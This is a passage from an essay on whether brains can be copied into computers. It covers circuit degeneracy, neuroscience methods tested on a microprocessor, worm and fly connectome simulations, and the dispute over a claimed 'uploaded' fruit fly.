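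Schulman leaves open whether a computer could reproduce a mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that it can't. They summarise the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that machines can only partially emulate complex systems, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the reasoning that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it.

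Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, and Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features they have in mind. A complex system changes its boundaries and the kinds of parts it has over time. Its parts interact in different ways and can switch roles. Several physical forces act in it at once. Energy from outside keeps it from settling down. Its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. It is also "non-ergodic", which means that averaging over its possible states does not predict the path it will take.

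Simon sets out the argument about emulation roughly as follows:

1. No computer model of a system with all seven features can be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the job at hand.
2. Brains have all seven features.
3. Without an adequate model of a brain, nobody can emulate it faithfully.
4. If nobody can emulate brains faithfully, then brains are not computers, meaning that computation does not explain human intelligence.
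5. So brains are not computers.

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) disputes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no adequate model is possible. The claim could mean that nobody currently knows how to build such a model, or that building one is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean logical impossibility, and compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they give no such proof. They survey existing mathematical methods, find that each falls short, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't come. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

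Rapaport also rejects a premise absent from Simon's version: that emulating the brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. His objection is relevant to functional substitutes, but not to whether anyone can emulate a brain.

Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that brains are complex and that complex systems have no adequate models, but disputes that brains therefore can't be emulated and that intelligence therefore isn't computation. Forecasters can't tell which houses a hurricane will hit a week from now, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, "emulating a brain" might mean predicting every choice one particular person will make, or it might mean producing a mind of the same general kind. The first may well be impossible, but it doesn't follow that intelligence isn't computation. The second doesn't require an exact model of any individual.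 Simon draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. People made music with it even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

Simon's reply seems to give up on copying individuals, which may disappoint someone who hopes to preserve their own mind. But exact prediction is too strict a test even for a copy of an individual. If a person's brain is chaotic, the same brain living through the same morning twice, with slightly different noise, might make different choices. Chaos doesn't rule out meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, which requires only that an emulation of an individual be more like the original brain than any other brain is, and that it keep most of the person's memories and skills.

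Rapaport's objection seems to me the stronger of the two.

Engineers have built useful models of language without having an exact one. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. Engineers have since trained networks that converse about almost anything, though with mistakes.

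Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the working parts of an organism are also complex systems is still a warning. If nobody could write accurate rules even for single neurons, the roadmap's assumption of component tractability would be false, and emulation would fail. Finding out whether such rules are possible takes experiments on neurons, because the definition of a complex system can't settle it.

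### Twenty million stomach circuits

While writing fairly realistic rules for some small circuits, researchers found another problem for anyone trying to copy a brain. Different sets of internal settings can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) demonstrated it with models of a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a repeating sequence.

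Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, for 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, for 135,000 combinations. Together these make 20,250,000 possible circuits, and the team simulated all of them over several months.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired their bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the range seen in the animals. In total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of all those tested, and they included all 150 combinations of neurons. One pair of circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though every setting the team compared differed at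 least threefold.

These were models, and *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) questioned whether real circuits vary in this way. Later measurements suggest that they do, though less than the models. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that any given quantity in the same identified neuron varies two- to sixfold between animals.

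Degeneracy suggests that many settings in a copy needn't be exactly right, but they do have to work together. Marder describes 164 model neurons that all fired one spike per burst. A model built from their average settings fired three spikes per burst. Combining measurements of one kind of ion channel from one animal with measurements of another kind from a second animal could easily produce a circuit that behaves like neither animal's.

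### Two circuits that pass the same tests

Degeneracy also means that a copy can match the original in every test and still differ inside. Suppose two hypothetical circuits have the same wiring diagram. In each, a stimulus excites an output neuron directly and also drives an inhibitory neuron, which inhibits the output neuron.

In circuit A, each unit of stimulus adds 3 spikes per second through the direct connection and removes 1 through the inhibitory neuron. In circuit B, each unit adds 5 and removes 3. The inhibitory neuron has a maximum firing rate, so in both circuits it can remove at most 30 spikes per second.

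| Test | Output of A (spikes per second) | Output of B (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus of 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Stimulus of 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 25 − 15 = 10 |
| Stimulus of 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Stimulus of 20 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Stimulus of 5, inhibitory neuron disabled | 15 | 25 |

An experimenter who tries every stimulus from 0 to 10 will get the same outputs from both circuits. More tests in that range won't help, because they measure only the difference between excitation and inhibition, which is 2 in both. At a stimulus of 20, the inhibitory neuron in B has reached its limit, so the outputs differ.

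Measuring both connections directly would distinguish A from B, but it would not guarantee a good copy. A copyist who measured B's connections correctly but didn't know that neurons have a maximum firing rate would predict 100 − 60 = 40 spikes per second for a stimulus of 20, when the real figure is 70. To avoid this mistake, the copyist needs to know about the limit, but not what the circuit is for.

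Real animals differ in the same hidden way. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) studied the circuit a sea slug uses to swim away from danger. In two slugs, a neuron in the circuit fired six bursts per swim. After the team blocked the same nerve connection in both, the neuron fired two bursts in one slug and five in the other. The strength of one inhibitory synapse largely accounted for such differences. Artificially strengthening or weakening this synapse changed how much the block impaired the circuit, but did not change normal swimming activity.

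Heat has a similar effect on the stomach circuit. Marder reports that all the crabs' rhythms look normal at 11°C but break down differently in each animal when the water gets hot enough. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, note that the cells that set the pace also have similar rhythms at moderate temperatures and very different ones at high temperatures. Someone who copied the circuit by studying it only at 11°C would have no sign that the copy was missing anything.

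### How to decide what to copy

Choosing which details of a brain to copy seems to require some theory of what they do. Sandberg and Bostrom concede this, despite their heading "Little need for whole-system understanding". They write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because somebody has to recognise which data are relevant.

A copyist could try to avoid the choice by copying everything. The roadmap notes that more detailed models generally require less understanding, because people understand the mechanics of molecules much better than the functions of brain areas. More detailed models also require more computing power. A model of every particle in a brain would require almost no neuroscience, but nobody could collect the data for it or run it. Data and computing power can therefore substitute for some understanding, as futurists hope, but substituting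 for all of it is infeasible.

The alternative is to experiment by changing a detail and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Prinz and colleagues did this on a large scale and found one synapse that mattered more than the rest, without needing a theory to identify it in advance. That synapse's strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the team had tried values up to 100 nanosiemens.

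*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a more direct test, in which researchers built 100 models of the stomach circuit with similar rhythms but different settings, then altered the settings at random. Every model was more sensitive to changes in the ion channels within its neurons than to changes in its synapses. If this is true of other circuits, it is a problem for copying a brain from its connectome, which contains little information about ion channels. The journal's editors cautioned that the result still needs testing in other networks.

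Experiments like these need a way to tell whether the circuit still works. Researchers knew that the stomach circuit's function depends on the timing of its bursts, so they could list 15 features to check. Nobody has a list like that for a piece of human cortex. To decide whether a copy should reproduce the time of every spike or only the average rate, researchers need some idea of what the rest of the brain does with the spikes, which is a modest piece of system-level understanding.

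Researchers could instead judge by the behaviour of the whole animal, but that requires a whole copy, and to make one they must first choose which details to include. Starting with a simple animal reduces this circularity, because researchers can correct their model of it before they move on to a larger one. They can also include too much detail at first and remove it piece by piece. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect early emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because their makers won't yet know what to leave out.

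Even so, the tests can cover only conditions that somebody thought to try. Researchers heated the crab circuits because they knew that temperature alters every protein, some more than others. Choosing a revealing test requires this kind of knowledge about the parts, and more of it when the goal is to copy an individual. Any of 452,516 sets of settings will produce a working model of a lobster's pyloric circuit, but modeling one particular lobster's circuit, including how it would fail in warm water, requires measuring that lobster and knowing what to measure.

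## Experiments on systems whose workings are already known

Neuroscientists cannot check their conclusions about the brain against a known answer. If an analysis of brain recordings suggests that a group of cells controls attention, further experiments may agree, but they often rely on similar methods and could share the same mistake. Researchers can test the analysis by applying it to a system that people built, where the right answer is already known. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) points out that trained artificial networks suit such tests because experimenters can observe everything in them and alter any part.

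*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) describes a thought experiment in which biologists try to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. When removing one wire stops the music, they follow the wire to the aerial and name the aerial the "Most Important Component". They eventually catalogue every part and connection. The catalogue helps if a part has visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. A trained repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, attributed the difference to engineers' use of a standard, quantitative language, the circuit diagram.

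### Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such an experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. They used a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is far more than anyone has recorded from a brain.

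Engineers know what a good explanation of a processor looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, small stores inside the chip. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards a description like this.

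The team used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the team recorded ten seconds of each game starting up. They then disabled the chip's 3,510 switching transistors one at a time, by jamming each one "on", and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Jamming any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. The rest, about 45%, made no difference.

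Each of the 186 transistors helps with some small general operation, such as adding two bits, that only one of the games happened to need at start-up. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude instead that some were Donkey Kong transistors and others were Space Invaders transistors.

The other methods had similar trouble:

| Method | What it found in the chip | What it failed to reveal |
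|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into "cell types" by their connections | Several types, some with real roles such as storing a bit | How the types work together; physically, the sorted transistors are all alike |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightnesses | Their actual jobs, which have no direct connection with brightness |
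| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across the group, as in neural tissue | What the transistors compute |
| Averaging activity over regions, as brain scans do | Rhythms that differ from region to region | That the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
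| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip uses those signals to process information |

These results support Linden's distinction between data and insight better than Linden's own examples from genetics do, because the data here were complete and more recording could not have helped. Jonas and Kording think that better experiments could have helped, such as making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation while they disabled its parts. Better theories could have helped too, since a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive, and a good laboratory would combine several methods and follow up the odd results. The study is therefore strong evidence against expecting data and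 routine analysis to produce an explanation, but much weaker evidence that neuroscientists could never work out a chip.

A chip is also an odd stand-in for a brain because it never learns. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, found a related problem in artificial networks that do learn. They trained a small network to classify each input in two independent ways, one easy and one hard. It did both perfectly, even on inputs it had not been trained on. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy classification explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one only about 5%. Many common analyses treat the largest source of variation as the most important, so they would pick out the easy classification and could miss the hard one.

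Comparisons between networks were misleading too. Neuroscientists often judge two systems similar if the same pairs of stimuli produce similar activity in both. By this measure, networks that had learned a set of hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks that had learned easier tasks. Nobody knows whether brains have the same imbalance. If they do, a model could match brain recordings well and still leave out some of the brain's most difficult computations.

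### How the Visual6502 group copied the chip

Jonas and Kording had a simulation to experiment on only because other people had already copied the chip. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, explain how the three of them, known as the Visual6502 group, did it. The 6502's designers had laid it out by hand on drafting boards, and no digital version of the design was available. The group worked from the object itself:

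1. They photographed the chip's surface through a microscope, stripped it down to the bottom layer, photographed that and aligned the images.
2. They traced every feature in the images as a polygon.
3. Software applied simple geometric rules about how the layers connect, and produced a list of the transistors and the wires between them.
4. A second program simulated the list, treating each transistor as a switch.

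According to the group's *F.A.Q*, James did the tracing in about a month of spare time, by hand because cleaning up after automatic tracing took longer. The group made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected them along the way, so it had an accurate list of connections as soon as the tracing was complete.

They did not need to work out the chip's logic first. The group's standard procedure, preserved in the NESdev Wiki's *The reverse engineering process*, is to simulate a chip before investigating its logic design. According to the F.A.Q, "almost no one, apart from the original designers" understands how the physical 6502 carries out its instructions. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, treat the chip as understood at every level. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because many students learn how processors work in general, though very few people have traced how this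 one works.

The group did need to understand the parts. They had to know which materials conduct, that a transistor forms where a certain kind of wire crosses the conducting layer underneath, and that the voltage on that wire turns the transistor on or off. They could ignore most of the remaining physics. Their simulated transistors switch instantly, and two rough rules cover the awkward cases. If a wire briefly connects to both power and ground, the simulation treats it as grounded. If two regions that nothing is driving become connected, both take the voltage of the region with more components. This second rule works, although the F.A.Q describes it as "completely non-physical".

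They also needed some knowledge of how engineers combine transistors. The photographs did not show which transistors were "pull-ups", which keep a wire at a high voltage until another transistor pulls it low. *NMOS Depletion Mode Transistors*, a page on the group's wiki, describes how they identified the pull-ups by "deduction and guesswork", starting from the usual design of a logic gate. Jonas and Kording put the number of inferred pull-ups at 1,018, more than a fifth of all the transistors. A connectome has similar gaps, but biologists have no designer's conventions to help fill them.

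The group could test the simulation by running Atari games on it, and anyone could see whether the right picture appeared. Researchers lack this kind of check for cortex.

The copy does not reproduce everything the 6502 does. The chip responds to some instructions that its designers never defined. One of them, 8B, makes the accumulator send and receive data at the same time, and the result depends on the strengths of competing transistors, the power supply and the temperature. The NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* records one Atari chip whose result for the same inputs changed from 46 to 66 to 6E (in base 16) as it warmed up. A simulation made of perfect switches has no temperature, so it can't reproduce this. As with the crabs' stomach circuits, some differences appear only when the temperature changes.

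For this chip, premise 1 is false if it requires system-level understanding and roughly true if it requires component-level understanding. Jonas and Kording gained little insight from the chip's connections and transistor rules, yet these were enough to run Donkey Kong. But the chip is a designed machine, and Schulman agrees that copying works for such systems.

### Filling in what the wiring leaves out

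The Visual6502 group knew how a transistor behaves before they began. Someone who copies a brain from its connectome will know the connections but not exactly how each neuron responds to its inputs. In a simple artificial network, the activity *r* of neuron *i* might follow this rule:

*r*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*(*g*ᵢ × Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ(*t*) + *b*ᵢ)

The sum adds the activity of the other neurons, each multiplied by the strength *w* of its connection to neuron *i*. The gain *g* sets how strongly the neuron responds to this total, the bias *b* sets how active it is without any input, and *f* is a fixed curve. Even a connectome that supplied every *w* would leave *g* and *b* unknown for every neuron.

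Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how well a network's activity can be predicted from its wiring when the settings of its individual neurons are unknown. They treated one artificial network, the "teacher", as if it were a brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's wiring but not its gains, biases and other single-neuron settings. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers had wiring from fruit flies, one from a larva's circuit for movement and the other from the adult circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

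Wiring alone often leaves many patterns of activity possible, which is another case of degeneracy. But after it was fitted to recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. Without the wiring, the predictions failed. The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall as mixtures of five independent patterns, the dimensionality is five. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons are most worth recording.

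This suggests that nobody would have to measure every neuron in a large brain to copy it, though the number that could be skipped depends on how many independent patterns the brain has. A fly's sense of direction has few, but a human brain that is talking, remembering and planning may have many. "Well above chance" is also a low standard for a copy, particularly one meant to preserve somebody's memories.

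### Accurate predictions from the wrong circuit

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) demonstrates a further danger of fitting a model to recordings, using a simulated zebrafish larva. The fish has a body, two cameras for eyes and a circuit that makes it swim along with moving stripes. The researchers recorded 36 units in the circuit while the fish watched four kinds of motion. They then had a language model write and improve hundreds of programs to predict the activity, training on three kinds of motion and keeping the fourth for a final test.

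The best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods on the familiar kinds of motion, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth kind. The researchers could see why by comparing it with the real circuit. One group of units, the late pretectum, gets its signals from another group, the early pretectum. The program largely left out those connections and instead linked the late units to each other, which are connections that do not exist in the fish.

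The team then repeated the search with a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This time the best program did far better on the unfamiliar motion, and its error in describing the circuit's connections was more than 30 times smaller. It also recovered which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. The software had filled in rules that the researchers deliberately withheld, which is roughly what the makers of an emulation want software to do. But the researchers had given it some help beyond the wiring, including the order of the circuit's stages and the role of its inputs.

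A more worrying result from the same fish is that when the researchers removed the true circuit's visual input, it predicted the activity worse than a crude guess that nothing would change. The circuit falls silent without input, but the recorded fish had been watching stripes the whole time. A test like this could lead researchers to reject the correct model of a real brain, because some of a real brain's inputs always go unrecorded.

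Lueckmann and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that used an artificial network in place of the brain. According to *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), the experiment tested whether two common methods of comparing models with brains could identify the network's architecture. It showed that a model can predict activity well without sharing the mechanism that produces it.

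### What a known system leaves out

All these tests start with parts that somebody already understands. The chip's transistors have three terminals and always respond to the same input in the same way. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's students were artificial networks like their teachers, so the fitting only had to find the right settings for roughly the right kind of equation. The simulated fish consists of smooth response curves and simple filters, which are among the first things a programmer would try. The researchers also had noiseless recordings of every unit they wanted to predict.

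Real neurons may not follow any equation that researchers have thought of. If a model leaves out something that neurons respond to, such as a hormone, fitting will adjust the gains and biases to compensate. The model may then match the recordings well but fail when the hormone level changes. Researchers cannot learn which terms a model of a brain needs from experiments on an artificial network, because whoever built the network chose its terms.

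A method's failure on a known system is some reason to doubt it on brains, but not a conclusive one, since a tool can suit one system and not another, as a stethoscope works on a heart but not on a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording concede that brain areas may be more specialised than regions of a chip, which could make some of their methods more informative on brains. But most of those methods are general statistical tools with little biology built into them, and a defender would need to explain which property of brains makes them work there. Success on a known system is somewhat weaker evidence. Any method for copying brains would have to be able to recover a circuit of 36 noiseless units, and the harder tests involve animals whose wiring researchers have mapped but whose neurons they only partly understand.

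## Attempts to simulate nervous systems from their wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the oldest test case. John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, after about fifteen years of work, tracing neurons by hand on printed electron micrographs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map has roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. Forty years later, nobody has a digital worm that does most of what a real one does. Schons acknowledges in *Building Brains on a Computer* that critics of brain emulation often raise this as an objection, and answers that small animals can be harder to record from than large ones.

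### Why the worm's map did not yield a worm

Like other connectomes, the worm's map doesn't show how strong the connections are or what properties the neurons have. The voltage of most worm neurons rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so a modeller needs to know which ion channels each cell has and how they behave. Researchers can measure this with a fine electrode, but only in a dissected, immobilised worm and in one or a few cells at a time. White's team also combined slices from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so the map doesn't describe any single worm. Later studies found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

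OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm. Its contributors had the wiring diagram, some recordings of neural activity and a model of the body. For most ion channels they had no worm measurements, so they borrowed values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm crawls, but it does not follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the muscles, but no sensory signals return to the neurons.

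BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body, adds the missing sensory feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its makers checked five neurons against electrode recordings and assigned the others parameters by functional group. They had no measurements of synaptic strength, so they used software to search for strengths that made the simulated neurons' activity rise and fall together as it does in recordings of real neurons. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. It had trouble moving forward when the makers deleted its synapses or gap junctions, so its movement depended partly on those connections.

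The match to the recordings is still weak evidence that the fitted synapses are right. The software could set synapses in ways that contradict what biologists know about each neuron's neurotransmitter, and because of degeneracy, many other settings might have matched the recordings equally well. BAAIWorm also has only this one behaviour.

The worm's wiring map leaves out some of the signals between its neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Using mutant worms, the team traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that reach other neurons without crossing a synapse. Many of these chemicals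 are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no worm simulation accounted for them.

Modellers had left something out of *x*, the list of quantities that determine what happens next in Sandberg and Bostrom's equations. Researchers needed an experiment on the parts to discover this, but they did not need a theory of worm behaviour.

Modellers have begun to check their simulations against these measurements. In late 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* modelled a core set of neurons, stimulated each simulated neuron in turn, and compared the effects with those that Randi and colleagues had measured. But the model in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, still has no extrasynaptic signalling. A month later, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis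 elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, which covers a worm simulation on a brain-inspired chip, listed "lack of complete biological ground truth" among the central barriers to simulating nervous systems.

Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple simulated neurons, so computing power was never the obstacle. Recording neural activity in worms is much harder. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in freely crawling ones. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

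The worm is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a nervous system. It is weaker evidence that a brain must be understood before it can be replicated, because modellers mostly lack measurements of the worm's parts rather than an idea of what its nervous system is for.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet models of it have made more accurate predictions. It helps that fly researchers can test predictions by switching chosen types of neuron on and off in living animals.

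Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, almost the entire brain of an adult fly. All of them follow the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron's voltage moves up or down with each incoming signal and leaks back towards its resting value in between. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. A spike changes the voltage of each receiving neuron by an amount that depends on three things:

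Δ*V* ∝ *W* × *n* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of synapses from the sender to the receiver, *s* is +1 if the sender excites and −1 if it inhibits, and *W* is the strength of a single synapse. The team took *n* from the connectome, *s* from software that infers neurotransmitters from electron microscope images, and the threshold and similar constants from earlier work on flies. That left only *W*, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. They set it so that driving the sugar-tasting neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

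The team then shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with the shuffled ones.

For a harder test, the researchers activated each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region in the model, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This figure somewhat overstates the model's skill, because most types have no effect, and predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. A more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm.

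The model's mistakes are also informative. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and the team suspects that it works by silencing another inhibitory type that otherwise holds back the feeding circuit. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the second type was already inactive and inhibiting it changed nothing. The model also failed to predict that a type called Usnea strongly affects feeding. A likely reason is that the model leaves out neuropeptides. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, real flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

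Shiu and colleagues could build their model without a theory of how the fly decides to eat, but they needed to know which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Biologists had spent decades finding that out. Without this knowledge, nobody could have given the model a meaningful input or interpreted its output. The model also simulates only what one signal does in an otherwise silent brain. Even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, and the team warns that the exact firing rates are probably wrong.

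### Training a connectome to see motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt differently with the unknown properties of neurons. They modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Without any knowledge of the wiring, they would have had to estimate well over a million connection strengths. They reduced the number of unknowns to 734 by taking the connections from electron microscopy and assuming that all cells of the same type are alike.

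The researchers set the 734 values based on the circuit's purpose, without using any recordings of neurons. They adjusted the values, using the methods engineers use to train artificial networks, until the model could tell how things were moving in film clips. They did this 50 times from different starting points, which gave 50 models with different settings, and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real fly neurons.

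Together, the ten models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. They also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, known to be sensitive to the direction of motion. When the team kept the wiring but chose the 734 values at random instead of training them on the task, the models still predicted responses to brightness well, but predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect to which, without the detailed wiring, also predicted badly.

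The team needed some system-level understanding, because they had to know that this circuit detects motion. They did not need to know how it does so, since training supplied the remaining details. The method will therefore suit circuits whose function researchers can state precisely, but nobody can yet write down a training task for most of the human cortex.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that Eon Systems, the San Francisco company he runs, had created "a real uploaded animal". In a video that spread widely, a virtual fly walks through a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats slices of banana, while lights flicker in a picture of its brain. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly works:

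1. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model of Shiu and colleagues. (Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.)
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. For example, two types control turning, another controls walking speed, and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that descend from the brain to the body.
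4. Controllers in NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, turn the commands into movements. The movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

The controllers, not the brain model, supply the ability to walk, which they had already learned by imitating real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how much each command neuron affects the body. They also added the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but the company calls that model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

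Most outside experts rejected the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in control of balance and walking can hide errors in the brain model, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a proper step. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might generate a walking fly.

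As a caution, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a virtual fly's body the nervous system of a worm. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system and worked equally well, since all the learning took place in the trained network.

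The sphinx is only a partial parallel to Eon's fly, because the sphinx's makers trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set that link by hand and trained only the walking controllers. The Transmitter, however, reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to join the parts. Some of the fly's behavior probably does depend on real wiring, because sugar almost never activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections. But that 2024 finding was about the brain model, and adding a body did not test it further.

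Andregg's claim of "91% behavior accuracy" seems to have the same origin. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, give 91% as the accuracy of the 2024 model across 164 predictions. That model had no body, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the fly in the video.

Andregg concedes that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, because nothing in the model changes the strength of its synapses. Real flies learn from experience. For instance, a male courts less after females reject him. Hunger, hormones and mating also alter how a fly responds to the same stimulus, and Eon Systems says its model mostly lacks these effects. Shiu told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

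Newer maps could supply some of what Eon lacked. The connectome behind its fly covers only the brain, but in a real fly the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements. The complete map of a male fly's nervous system that Januszewski and Jain announced in September 2026 includes the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a second project, which traced how a fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. Modellers could use these maps to replace some of Eon's ready-made controllers and hand-picked numbers with real wiring, but the maps do not show how synapses change when a fly learns.

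### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

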